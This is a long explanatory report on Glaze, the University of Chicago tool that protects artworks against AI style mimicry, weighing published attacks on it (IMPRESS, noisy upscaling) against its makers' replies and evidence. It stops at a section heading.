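# How Ben Zhao and Shawn Shan answered attacks on Glaze

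## What Glaze does and what its makers claimed

Glaze is a free program that makes small changes to an image of an artwork so that an AI image generator trained on it fails to pick up the artist's style. It comes from the SAND Lab, a University of Chicago research group led by computer science professors Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry*. Shawn Shan, then a doctoral student there, was first author of the paper that introduced the tool, *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). The paper reported more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023, three months after the release. Other researchers have since published ways to remove or get around the changes. Zhao and Shan answered with their own tests, new versions of the program, and an argument that protection need not be perfect to be worth having.

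### Style mimicry

In this report, style mimicry means using an image generator to make new pictures in a particular artist's style without the artist's consent. The mimic starts with a base model, which is an image generator as its developers released it. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, is the usual choice. If the artist is famous, the base model may already be able to reproduce the style. For example, typing the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski into a prompt produces pictures in his style because the training data included many of his pictures labeled with his name.

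The models are less able to imitate most working artists, so a mimic has to fine-tune the base model by downloading a small set of the artist's pictures and training it a little further on them. According to Shan and colleagues, this can take as few as 20 pictures and about 18 minutes on a cheap consumer graphics card. The fine-tuned model can then draw any subject in a style close to the artist's. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and posted the model for others to use.

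Independent artists mostly live on commissions and find customers by showing their work online, where mimics also find it. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them full-time or part-time artists. Of the artists, 97% expected mimicry to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 88% expected it to discourage students from studying art. Among those who posted work online, 53% had already taken some of it down or posted less, or expected to. More than half of that group thought this would hurt their careers significantly. Artists passed the survey around their own professional groups, so people already worried about AI were probably overrepresented.

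### How the program alters an image

A generator such as Stable Diffusion works on a condensed form of each picture rather than directly on pixels. A component called the feature extractor turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, its internal representation, and a decoder turns such lists back into pictures. Pictures that the model treats as alike lie close together in this space of numbers. People judge likeness differently, so a change that a viewer barely notices can move a picture a long way in the model's space. Researchers call such a change a perturbation, and Glaze's makers also call it a cloak.

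The lab had already used the idea against facial recognition in a tool named Fawkes. When the team adapted Fawkes to paintings, it scored only 41% in artists' ratings of the protection. Fawkes could make only small visible changes, and it spread them across everything in the picture, including the shapes and positions of objects, while a mimic mainly wants to copy the style. Nobody has a mathematical definition of style, so Glaze has to isolate it indirectly.

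The program first chooses a target style that differs from the artist's own. It calculates the average position in the model's space of the artist's pictures and of each candidate style (the 2023 tests used 1,119 styles). It then picks a style at random from those moderately far from the artist's, between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. Fauvism would be a poor target for an impressionist because many viewers would not notice the difference.

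Next, an existing style-transfer model redraws the artwork in the target style while keeping its subject and composition. For example, it might redraw a picture of a harbour as an oil painting in the style of Van Gogh. The artist never posts this copy. The program uses it only to decide in which direction to change the original. Because the two pictures share their content, most of the difference between their representations comes from style.

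Last comes the search for the perturbation itself. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, a short paper of December 2023, wrote the problem as follows:

$$\min_{\delta_x} \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta_x) - \mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T)) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta_x,\, x) < p_G$$

Here $x$ is the original artwork, $T$ is the target style, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the style-transferred copy. The perturbation is $\delta_x$, so the artist posts $x+\delta_x$. $\mathcal{E}$ is the feature extractor, and the double bars with the subscript 2 mean straight-line distance. Glaze searches for the pixel change that brings the posted image as close as possible to the copy, as the model represents them, without changing the artwork's look too much.

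The condition on the right sets that limit by requiring the LPIPS score to stay below a budget, $p_G$. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing an image-recognition network's responses to them. This tracks human judgement better than adding up pixel differences. The team used a budget of 0.05 in the experiments of its first paper and gave 0.07 as the default setting in December.

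A larger budget gives stronger protection but makes the change more visible. At 0.05, more than 92% of the artists surveyed were willing to post the altered picture on their own websites. At 0.2, where the change is obvious, about a third were still willing. Several explained that they already put up with watermarks or low resolution to protect their work.

A model fine-tuned on glazed pictures learns to associate the artist with a style somewhere between the real one and the target. Zhao told TechCrunch that the shift never reaches 100% and that the output is "some sort of hybrid". The team thought this was enough, because a mimic has little use for a realist portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes.

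### The tests behind the 92% and 85% figures

Shan and colleagues claimed in the 2023 paper that Glaze disrupted mimicry with more than 92% success in normal conditions and more than 85% against countermeasures. Both figures were based mainly on artists' ratings. The team collected 26 to 34 unpublished works from each of four living artists and 30 works by each of 195 historical ones. It fine-tuned generators on 80% of each artist's pictures, with and without Glaze, and had them produce new pictures from captions of the rest. Artists then compared four originals with four imitations and rated the protection on a five-point scale, on which only "successful" and "very successful", the top two points, counted as success. These ratings covered the four living artists and nine of the historical ones, and at least ten people judged each attempt.

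Shan and colleagues also scored Glaze automatically using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP picked the three most likely genres for each imitation, and the imitation counted as a success for Glaze if the artist's real genre was not among them. The team dropped this score in October 2023 because CLIP does not account for image quality.

When testing countermeasures, the team assumed a mimic who knows how Glaze works and has the same feature extractor as Glaze. Security researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. Robust mimicry means that such a mimic succeeds even though every training image was protected. The table gives the artists' ratings for attacks on Stable Diffusion, except in the row for scenario.gg, a commercial service that did not disclose its model.

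| What the mimic did | Ratings that called the protection successful |
|---|---|
| Trained on unprotected work | 4.6% (living artists), 4.2% (historical) |
| Trained on glazed work | 94.3% (living artists), 93.3% (historical) |
| Uploaded glazed work to scenario.gg | 92.5% (living artists), 92.1% (historical) |
| Used a different feature extractor from the artist's | 90.2% to 91.3% |
| Had a training set with only a quarter of the work glazed | 87.2% |
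| Added random noise to the training images | 91.2% to 92.9% |
| Did the same, then ran a denoiser on the imitations | 89.3% |
| Compressed the training images as JPEGs | 87.4% to 93.4% |
| Did the same, then ran an upscaler on the imitations | 85.3% |
| Retrained the feature extractor to ignore Glaze | above 88.7% |

The countermeasure in the last row, which its inventors call robust training, uses pairs of glazed and original pictures. The mimic trains the feature extractor until it represents both pictures in a pair the same way, then refits the rest of the generator to it. This weakened the perturbation's effect but spoiled the generated pictures. The team also tried outlier detection, which uses software to find glazed pictures so the mimic can discard them. It caught fewer than 53% of them, and more than a third of the pictures it flagged weren't glazed.

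Shan and colleagues argued that only professional artists can reliably judge whether someone has copied a style. That is reasonable, although many of the artists who rated Glaze had a stake in its success. They do not seem to have given favorable ratings automatically, since under 5% called the protection successful when the work had none.

A bigger weakness is that artists gave Glaze credit when an imitation was simply of poor quality, and noise, heavy compression and robust training all produce poor pictures. The 85% figure was therefore vulnerable to a method that removed the perturbation and kept the quality. The team came close to testing such a method, but it ran its denoiser and upscaler on finished imitations, after the generator had already learned from damaged training images. Noisy upscaling, an attack that other researchers made public in June 2024, adds noise to the glazed picture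 and has an upscaling model redraw it before any fine-tuning starts. It is a form of purification, which means processing a protected image to remove the perturbation before training on it.

### What the makers admitted

Glaze's makers hoped it would give artists some protection until laws and regulations caught up, but they were "under no illusion" that it would hold in the long run. They wrote that a future countermeasure might overcome any technique they used and leave pictures that artists had already protected open to mimicry. This could happen because an artist has to publish first, and a mimic can then wait for a better method and apply it to an image that nobody can now change. Researchers call this the attacker's second-mover advantage.

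Mimics had already downloaded much of established artists' work from sites such as ArtStation, and could train on those older, unglazed pictures. Some kinds of art were also hard to protect. Zhao gave TechCrunch the example of an architectural sketch, where black lines on white paper leave almost nowhere to put a perturbation. In slides for the 2023 conference talk, Shan and colleagues listed two risks they had weighed before releasing Glaze: it was not future-proof, and it "could be misunderstood".

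### The first claims of a break

Spawning made the first public claim to have beaten Glaze in *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, published in 2023, soon after the program became available. Spawning ran a competing scheme, in which artists opt out of AI training and Spawning passes their requests to AI developers. It reported bypassing Glaze in less than an hour.

Spawning glazed eight works by Salvador Dalí at the default settings, then applied a "deglazing" process that it did not describe. It fine-tuned one model on the glazed pictures and another on the deglazed ones, and asked each for a painting of a clock, using a made-up word in place of Dalí's name. In Spawning's view, which it called subjective, both models' pictures clearly conveyed Dalí's style, although traces of the perturbation were visible in the glazed model's pictures.

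Spawning's evidence is thin. It showed results for one painter and one prompt, and used no outside judges. It also didn't train a third model on unaltered pictures, so it had no ordinary mimicry to compare the results with. Spawning also had an interest in the outcome, and argued in the same post that opting out was quicker than glazing and wasted less energy.

Dalí was an awkward choice because base models had already learned his style well. A model can draw on that training whatever the fine-tuning images look like, and a prompt for a clock makes a Dalí-like image more likely. The University of Chicago page on Glaze now warns that the tool is less effective, or not effective, for styles that base models have already learned, and names Van Gogh as an example. The makers claimed more in 2023, when they tested historical painters as the harder case for that reason and still reported 93.3%.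 That claim would have covered painters like Dalí, whom the current warning excludes.

Spawning said it had shared its findings with the Glaze team, which does not appear to have published a reply. The team did answer two other attacks, which it considered the most serious of the first three months. One used PEZ, a method that takes a single picture and finds a prompt to reproduce its style. The team tried it on *Musa Victoriosa*, a glazed painting by Karla Ortiz, and judged that the imitation failed, probably because Glaze alters the same representation that PEZ uses. The other attack repeatedly smoothed the pixels of glazed pictures to remove the perturbation. The team fine-tuned a model on smoothed pictures and concluded that the protection survived. For both attacks, Shan and colleagues printed sample images but gave no artists' ratings, so these replies are not much more rigorous than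 Spawning's test. Spawning never named its method, which may also have been smoothing.

The team ended the 2023 paper by stating that it had "not yet observed any successful attacks against Glaze". Shan repeated the sentence unchanged in his 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*. On the project's own page, however, the team lists two known attacks, the IMPRESS purification method of late 2023 and the noisy upscaler, and acknowledges that the second had "significant results". The page does not list Spawning's attack.

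## Is imperfect protection better than none?

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), who made the noisy upscaler public that June, concluded that artists should not rely on Glaze or any similar tool. They argued that the weakness lies in the whole approach, so an update cannot fix it. Two of the four, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, had made much the same case in 2021 against Fawkes, the Chicago lab's earlier tool for photographs of faces.

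Zhao, Shan and their colleagues replied on the Glaze Project website. They acknowledged that the attack weakened Glaze but argued that a tool can be valuable without being future-proof. Both sides accept that someone may eventually defeat any version of Glaze, but they disagree about whether artists are better off with it until then.

### The case for an imperfect tool

Zhao and Shan start from the harm artists already suffer. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, 24% of artists believed AI art had already affected their job security, and another 53% expected it to within three years. Imitations can also push an artist's own pictures down the search results that bring in customers. Greg Rutkowski searched for his name in 2022 and found "fake works, signed by my name", according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025).

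Legal action is slower. The painter Karla Ortiz and two other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and other companies in January 2023, and the case was still pending when the magazine's article came out in March 2025. In Techlife News' *Artists Are Taking Things Into Their Own Hands to Protect Their Work* (2024), the team said that lawsuits and regulation might change how Microsoft or OpenAI operate, but that smaller AI firms outside the United States might carry on as before.

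The Glaze Project compares its tool with virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters. None of these stops every attack, and their makers have to keep updating them, but they are still very useful. The team believes most artists already think of Glaze this way and will run their pictures through each new version as needed. It thinks Hönig and colleagues underestimate how much effort artists will make to protect their work.

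A weakened perturbation may not change the name a facial recognition system gives, but Shan and colleagues argued that it still shows in a generated picture. Since they consider the resulting hybrid style useless to a mimic, their reasoning implies that mimicry succeeds only if a countermeasure removes nearly all of the perturbation without spoiling the image. This is a fair point against crude methods such as heavy compression, but it doesn't apply to a method that meets both conditions.

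Imperfect protection also takes copiers some time and skill to overcome, and some will give up. In 2025 Shan described the lab's tools as a deterrent, meant to push AI companies towards dealing with artists. That argument suits Nightshade, which the lab released in early 2024, better than it suits Glaze. Nightshade targets companies that collect pictures in bulk. It alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns false associations, such as drawing a chair when asked for a cat. Glaze mainly hinders people who fine-tune a finished model on one artist's work, and few of them would ever negotiate a licence.

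A company also has little reason to negotiate if it can remove the perturbations cheaply. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers have built LightShed, a method that detects and removes the changes made by both tools. Detection alone would not harm artists, because a company that recognized protected pictures and left them out of its training data would be doing what the artists wanted.

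### The case against relying on it

Hönig and colleagues base their argument on the attacker's second-mover advantage. A forger who has downloaded a protected picture can choose any base model, fine-tuning script or purification method and, if one fails, try another on the same file.

Updating Glaze doesn't protect copies of a picture that are already online. The artist can replace the picture on their own site, but an internet archive may still hold the older copy. Hönig and colleagues made this point about Glaze 2.1, which the Glaze team released in response to their attack. They said that pictures protected with earlier versions remained vulnerable, whatever the update did for new ones. They added that Glaze has to work for all its users, while a forger may only care about one of them. Artists also can't check how well Glaze protects their own style.

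In the same paper, Hönig and colleagues warn about false confidence. An artist who believes that Glaze works may publish pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. If a forger then gets past the protection, the artist is worse off than with no tool at all. For this to happen, Glaze must lead the artist to publish more, and someone able to defeat it must want that artist's style. The researchers did not measure how often either is true.

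### The Fawkes precedent

Both arguments go back to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021). Fawkes alters photographs of a person so that a facial recognition system trained on them fails to recognize that person in new, unaltered photographs. The lab released it in July 2020, and it had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described the contest as a game in which, each round, users post newly altered photographs and the company training the system adds them to its collection. Suppose that in round five the company finds a way to overcome the alterations used in the first three rounds. It can then train on the photographs from those rounds and ignore everything newer. They therefore rejected the idea of an "arms race" in which better alterations would counter better recognition systems. To stay safe, a user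 would need an alteration that defeated every future system for as long as their face remained recognizable.

They tested two ways a facial recognition company could defeat such tools. In the first, they ran Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of celebrities and trained a system to treat the altered and original versions alike. Before this training, the system misidentified users of the tools 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without protection. Afterwards, it recognized both groups equally well. The second way was to wait for newer recognition models. MagFace, published in March 2021, defeated Fawkes although its developers had not designed it to do so.

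The Chicago lab released a major update to Fawkes in April 2021, and it fooled one recognition model 100% of the time. But when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues protected half of each user's photographs with the old version and half with the new one, the model's error rate fell to 6%. The update therefore gave almost no protection to people who had already posted many photographs under the old version.

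The result applies only partly to art. A recognition system can identify someone from a single good match, so even one unprotected photograph can greatly reduce the protection. A generator learns a style from the whole training set, and artists still rated the protection highly when only a quarter of the pictures had it. Faces also change slowly, whereas more than 81% of the artists in the Glaze survey said their style had changed over their careers. Half of those artists were less concerned about theft of their old styles.

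Many artists also add new work quickly. More than 40% of those with work online expected to post over a quarter of their current total each year. An update to Glaze can therefore help more than the update to Fawkes did, especially for artists early in their careers. Established artists gain less because their styles have settled and mimics already have much of their work.

### Did the Glaze team describe its critics fairly?

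The Glaze Project summed up the critics' message as advice not to develop or release tools that someone might one day break, because "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". Hönig and colleagues made the narrower claim that insecure tools "may mislead artists" into thinking it is safe to release their work, which could leave them worse off than if they had been more cautious without a tool. This claim concerns only artists who would otherwise have held work back.

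They also did not call for an end to research on such tools. They asked for tougher tests and said that users need "exceptionally high degrees of confidence" in a technique that has had wide press coverage. The team's reading is still understandable, because elsewhere the researchers called the tools "broken from day one" and said that they provide only a false sense of security. A reader could easily conclude from those passages that the researchers saw no value in the tools at all.

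The two sides agree more about the long term. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues thought legislation was the only hope against facial recognition, and Hönig and colleagues hoped for better "non-technical protections" for artists. Zhao and Shan also regard Glaze as a stopgap until the law catches up. On the tool's University of Chicago page, the team cites the 2021 paper when it warns that Glaze may not be future-proof.

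The team answered the broader claim but mostly did not address the artist who publishes too much because of Glaze. Its partial answer is that artists understand the risk. Shan and colleagues said they had repeatedly told users, on the website, on Twitter and by email, that Glaze is not a permanent solution. However, artists can also read on the University of Chicago page that compressing a picture, smoothing it or adding noise does not break Glaze. The page does mention noisy upscaling, an attack that begins by adding noise, but only further down, among the risks. An artist who stops at the earlier passage will come away too confident.

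### How far the firewall analogy holds

A spam filter checks each message as it arrives, so if spammers find a way past it, its makers can update it to block later messages of that kind. An update to Glaze protects the work an artist posts afterwards, but not the copies a forger has already saved.

Glaze is more like encryption than a spam filter. Someone who keeps a copy of an encrypted file can read it years later if anyone breaks the cipher, and encrypting the original again does not protect that copy. Users can also see when a spam filter fails, because the spam turns up in their inbox, but an artist may never learn that a forger has succeeded.

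Suppose an artist has 60 pictures online protected by an old version of Glaze, which forgers can now defeat, and adds 40 protected by a new version, which they cannot. A forger needs about 18 pictures, the number Hönig and colleagues used for each artist.

| What the forger trains on | Old version | New version | Does the update help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pictures | 60 | 40 | Probably |
| 18 pictures chosen at random | About 11 | About 7 | Probably |
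| 18 pictures posted before the update | 18 | 0 | No |
| 18 pictures from the artist's site, after the artist has re-glazed everything | 0 | 18 | Yes |

The "probably" in the first two rows is based on the artists' ratings for partly glazed sets in the 2023 tests. A forger who knows about the update can avoid the problem by sorting the pictures by date. To prevent this, the artist would have to keep at least 43 of the 60 older pictures from the forger, which is unlikely if the forger, or anyone willing to share, downloaded the portfolio before the update.

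Re-glazing pictures with the new version still makes sense because it defeats a forger who arrives later and takes only what is on the site. At the speeds Shan and colleagues reported in 2023, re-glazing 60 pictures would take more than seven hours on an ordinary processor, or 72 minutes on a powerful graphics card. A beginner with nothing online under the old version gets the full benefit of the update without re-glazing anything, at least until someone defeats the new version too.

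The analogy therefore holds for new work and for forgers without older copies, but not for pictures that forgers already have, which were the main concern of Hönig and colleagues.

### Casual and determined copiers

How much Glaze helps also depends on who is copying. A casual copier downloads a portfolio and runs a standard fine-tuning script or uploads the pictures to a commercial service. If the results are poor, this person may give up or pick another artist. Switching helps the artist who used Glaze but moves the harm to someone else, and it becomes harder as more artists protect their work. A determined copier wants one specific style and will look for a way past Glaze or wait for one.

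Getting around Glaze takes little extra work for someone who knows how. Hönig and colleagues built their methods mostly from existing tools because they wanted to show what a low-skilled forger could manage. Noisy upscaling adds two processing steps before fine-tuning and requires no access to the model's inner workings. Casual copiers are probably held back mainly because they don't know such a method exists.

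A determined copier can also save casual ones the effort by sharing the finished model, as the Reddit user who imitated Hollie Mengert did. People share such models on CivitAI, an online marketplace. Glaze may add an afternoon's work for the maker of such a model, but people who download it can ignore the protection. Because only one person has to succeed, the argument that Glaze helps by making copying harder is weakest for artists in high demand and most convincing for those whom nobody is especially eager to copy.

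### Evidence that would decide the matter

Whether artists gain overall from Glaze depends partly on what they would do without it. About half of the surveyed artists who posted work online had cut back or expected to, which suggests that the rest would have kept posting much as before. Those artists have little to lose from using Glaze except a slight change to their pictures and the time it takes to run.

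False confidence is more dangerous for artists who would otherwise have posted less of their work online. But many of them expected that keeping work offline would hurt their careers, so an artist might reasonably accept some risk of mimicry to keep finding customers. These survey answers describe intentions, which people do not always follow.

Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* reports that demand for WebGlaze, the invitation-only online version, surged in June 2024, the month in which the noisy upscaler became public. Hundreds of requests arrived each day, and many artists waited weeks or months for access. News of the attack evidently did not deter all of them, but the article linked the surge to technology companies' plans to train AI on users' posts. A request for access also does not show whether an artist knew about the attack or later published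 more because of Glaze.

Researchers could get better evidence from that waiting list by comparing how much work artists post after receiving an invitation with how much those still waiting post. They could also ask both groups how safe they think glazed pictures are. If artists with access publish pictures they would otherwise have withheld, and overestimate the protection, the critics' warning is well founded. The team could also count how many installed copies of Glaze move to each new version, since the program contacts its servers to check for updates. This would partly test the claim that artists keep up, but it would not show how many old pictures they re-glaze.

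Testing whether Glaze stops ordinary copiers would require a different experiment. Researchers could ask ordinary users of image generators to imitate glazed and unglazed portfolios, without telling them about purification, and record how many succeed and how long they take. They could also count the models shared on sites such as CivitAI to see whether artists who use Glaze are imitated less often than equally popular artists who don't. A large difference on both measures would support Zhao and Shan's case even if every determined copier could still bypass Glaze.

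## Whether the attackers' tests were fair

Zhao, Shan and their colleagues defended imperfect protection, but they also disputed the evidence that anyone had defeated Glaze. They raised good objections to the tests of IMPRESS, the purification method from late 2023. The evidence for the noisy upscaler was harder to dismiss, because Hönig and colleagues had planned their study with those objections in mind.

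### How IMPRESS works

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, started from a side effect of Glaze. A generator such as Stable Diffusion can convert a picture into an internal representation and rebuild it from that, without any prompt. An ordinary painting comes back almost unchanged, but a glazed one looks visibly different because Glaze has moved its representation towards another style. In their example, a glazed Monet looked more like a Picasso after being rebuilt.

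IMPRESS searches for a picture that survives this round trip and still looks like the glazed one:

$$\min_{x_{pur}} \lVert x_{pur} - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_{pur})) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_{pur}, x_{ptb}) - \Delta_L,\, 0)$$

Here $x_{ptb}$ is the glazed picture and $x_{pur}$ is the purified one. $\mathcal{E}$ is the feature extractor and $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder, so the left-hand term measures how much the picture changes when the model takes it in and rebuilds it. The right-hand term adds a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, if the purified picture looks more different from the glazed one than $\Delta_L$ allows. The program starts from the glazed picture plus a little noise and adjusts it over 3,000 steps, without needing the original.

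Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight historical painters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 24 works by each painter and generated 100 imitations per painter. They scored the imitations with CLIP, as the Glaze team had done, and counted each one as successful if the painter's genre was among CLIP's top three predictions. The success rate was 90.8% after training on unaltered paintings, 42.5% after training on glazed ones and 87.0% after training on purified ones. With a second automatic classifier, the rates were 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%.

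The attackers tested their own version of Glaze, written from the description in the Glaze paper, rather than the real program. They always used Picasso's Cubism as the target style because that style protected best. Even so, their version was much weaker than the Glaze team's results would suggest. CLIP still recognized the genre in 42.5% of imitations of glazed work, whereas the Glaze team had reported about 4% for historical painters.

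Cao and colleagues also tried to make Glaze resist IMPRESS by requiring each glazed picture to come back unchanged after the model encoded and decoded it. IMPRESS still brought the success rate back to 81.9%. They suspected that the two aims conflict, since Glaze works by making the model encode a picture incorrectly, and an incorrectly encoded picture will not come back unchanged.

### The Glaze team's reply

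Cao and colleagues shared their code with the Glaze team before publication. In their December 2023 reply, Shan and colleagues objected that the test had used famous dead painters. Glaze is meant for living artists, and a base model already trained on a painter's work, as with Dalí in Spawning's test, can fill in parts of the style that purification fails to recover. Cao and colleagues had also excluded painters whose work CLIP often misclassified, which probably favored familiar styles. But familiarity cannot explain the whole result. The same base model reached only 42.5% with glazed paintings, so purification must have removed much of the protection.

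The team also objected to the CLIP score. CLIP still classifies a bad cubist painting as cubist, and purification often damages a picture. Genre is also much broader than one artist's style. Monet, Camille Pissarro and Childe Hassam, three of the eight painters, were all impressionists, so a picture in Monet's style would have counted as a successful imitation of Pissarro. The second classifier had the same weakness because it sorted pictures into the same genres.

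This objection is correct, but the team had published CLIP scores for Glaze. It stopped using them in October 2023, the month the IMPRESS paper appeared, so Cao and colleagues could hardly have accounted for the change. However, when the team tested countermeasures for its first paper, it relied only on artists' ratings, because CLIP ignores image quality.

Finally, Shan and colleagues said that IMPRESS damaged even unprotected paintings, blurring them and removing their texture. Cao and colleagues had reported that it hardly affected such paintings. Their models scored 91.2% with CLIP after training on purified originals and 90.8% after training on untouched ones. Both teams could be right, since CLIP scores may not reflect the blur. A forger has no reason to purify an unprotected picture, so the damage matters mainly because it suggests what IMPRESS does to the texture of glazed pictures.

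For their own tests, Shan and colleagues used art by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, and by two nineteenth-century painters whose work has smooth surfaces, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin. They reported that the imitations had many visible flaws after purification. They suggested that smooth surfaces are difficult for IMPRESS because it has to restore them very precisely.

The team's tests were less thorough than the ones it criticized. It published sample images but no ratings or success rates. It explained that ordinary online raters often lack the expertise to judge mimicry and that professional artists can be too expensive, although more than a thousand artists had taken part in the research for its first paper. The samples include imitations based on original art and on purified art but none based on glazed art, so readers can't tell how much protection IMPRESS removed.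 The team also used a stronger perturbation than Cao and colleagues, with a budget of 0.07 instead of 0.05. It gave good reasons to doubt the 87.0% figure but little indication of what the right figure would be.

### A study with human judges

Hönig and colleagues cited these objections and tried to address them. They did not use automatic scores. They chose five historical artists, including Albrecht Dürer, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper, and five contemporary artists from ArtStation. The Glaze team had used two of the contemporary artists in its tests. Hönig and colleagues checked that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could not imitate the contemporary artists from their names alone. They could not search the model's training data because the dataset was no longer online.

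Hönig and colleagues presented their study in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. For each artist, they ran 18 pictures through Glaze 1.1.1 at its strongest setting, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results, and generated pictures from ten prompts for subjects such as a shoe or an astronaut riding a horse. They repeated this with two similar protection tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

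Each judge saw samples of the artist's real work beside two generated pictures of the same subject, one from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on the unprotected originals. The judge chose the higher-quality picture and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, so the ten prompts produced 50 judgments per artist on each question.

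The success rate is the percentage of judgments that favored the picture based on protected art. For example, after noisy upscaling of one contemporary artist's glazed work, 22 of 50 quality judgments favored the picture based on it, a success rate of 44%. If Glaze had no effect, the judges would split evenly, so a rate of 50% means that they could detect no protection. A rate near 0% means that Glaze almost always made the imitation worse.

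The table gives the averages for Glaze across all ten artists. DiffPure uses a second image generator to partly redraw each protected picture. IMPRESS++ is Hönig and colleagues' extended version of IMPRESS.

| What the forger did | Success rate, quality | Success rate, style |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on glazed art | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Added random noise | 29.6% | 35.4% |
| Used IMPRESS++ | 35.4% | 27.8% |
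| Used DiffPure | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| Used noisy upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Took the best of the four methods for each picture | 56.6% | 51.2% |

Noisy upscaling worked best of the four methods. Its upscaling model was trained on pictures with random noise added, so it can remove the noise the forger adds, and most of the perturbation with it. The median success rate across artists was about 40% with the two questions combined.

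That is a large but not total loss of protection. Eight of the ten artists had combined rates below 50%, and judges still preferred the imitation based on unprotected art about six times in ten. Hönig and colleagues described the results of their best methods as "indistinguishable" on average from ordinary mimicry. For Glaze, only the last row of the table supports this, and that row is biased in the attacker's favor. The winning method is selected using the same votes that determine its score, so lucky votes push the rate up. The forger also had four attempts at each picture, while the model trained on unprotected art had only one.

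### Famous and contemporary artists

Noisy upscaling succeeded at similar rates for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), but these figures combine all three protection tools. In the detailed results, the rates for Glaze alone were 43.0% for historical artists and 38.0% for contemporary ones. One contemporary artist with a rate of 21% accounts for most of the difference.

When the forger trained directly on glazed art, the rates were 32.2% for historical artists and 20.8% for contemporary ones. Glaze therefore seems to have protected contemporary artists better initially, as its makers said. But noisy upscaling raised the rate by 17 points for contemporary artists and 11 points for historical ones, so it removed more of the contemporary artists' protection. The objection that purification does little against unfamiliar artists therefore does not apply to this attack.

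Hönig and colleagues' own judges gave the Glaze team some support about IMPRESS on style, the point that mattered most to the team. For contemporary artists, IMPRESS++ lowered the success rate on style from 27.2% to 20.0%, so the judges found the purified imitations less faithful than imitations based directly on glazed art. For historical artists, the rate barely changed. IMPRESS++ did improve image quality for both groups, and Hönig and colleagues considered the main idea of IMPRESS sound.

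### The fine-tuning script

Hönig and colleagues concluded that Glaze often failed even when the forger made no attempt to get around it. In their tests of that case, judges preferred the imitation based on glazed art to the one based on unprotected art about 30% of the time. The researchers calculated that Glaze's original results implied at most 10%. In those results, mimicry failed in about 4% of cases with unprotected art and succeeded in about 6% with glazed art. An imitation based on glazed art should win only if it succeeds or the one based on unprotected art fails.

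The attackers thought the likely reason was a difference in fine-tuning scripts. They used a standard script from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The script that the Glaze team sent them used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper had named version 2.1. The Glaze team's script also produced worse imitations of unprotected art, which suggests that the team had tested its tool against a weaker mimicry method than it intended.

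Artists cannot choose a forger's script, so it was fair for the attackers to use a different one. A tool that works only with its makers' script would have little practical use. This also applies to the December 2023 reply, because the team used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for those tests too.

The comparison with the 10% ceiling is less convincing. In a separate check, judges called the imitations based on unprotected art successful in just over 70% of cases. Nearly 30% therefore failed, compared with 4% in the Glaze team's tests. By the same calculation, the ceiling for this study would be about 36%, and a result of 30% would not show that Glaze performed worse than claimed.

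The evidence is better for a weakness in the comparison with the other tools. When the forger trained directly on protected art, the success rate for quality was 22.2% with Glaze, 11.6% with Anti-DreamBooth and 9.0% with Mist. Glaze also had the highest success rate for style. Hönig and colleagues used the same base model and baseline method, training on unprotected art, for all three tools, so a poor baseline cannot explain the difference. They also showed that Glaze protected one artist, Stas Voloshin, much better with the Glaze team's script than with their own script. They showed this only in sample images, so the script's effect on the other artists remains uncertain.

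### Judges who were not artists

The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The Glaze team had already questioned whether such people could judge mimicry. Hönig and colleagues agreed that artists would have been better, but most of those they approached did not want to help with a study of Glaze's weaknesses. A few did say that the methods had successfully copied their styles. The researchers added that non-artists' opinions matter because non-artists may be the ones buying the art, and an artist can lose work if customers accept an imitation. That argument is reasonable for many private commissions, though an art director might be harder to satisfy.

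The choice of judges also tends to favor the attacker. Judges who cannot tell two pictures apart choose at random, which pushes the success rate towards 50%, the score for a perfect attack. This was a problem in the pilot study, where answers were barely better than chance, so the researchers added a training session and extra questions about details such as noise and artifacts. They also included test pairs with a clear right answer and accepted only people who got at least 80% of them right.

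The test pairs were fairly easy. For quality, one picture had random noise added, and for style, one had been turned into something like a photograph. A judge who passed was paying attention and could see large differences, but might not notice a subtle change in an artist's brushwork. The low scores for direct training on protected art show that the judges could see obvious damage. Artists might have noticed more of Glaze's effect after noisy upscaling than these judges did, so 40% could overstate the attack's success.

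### Differences between artists

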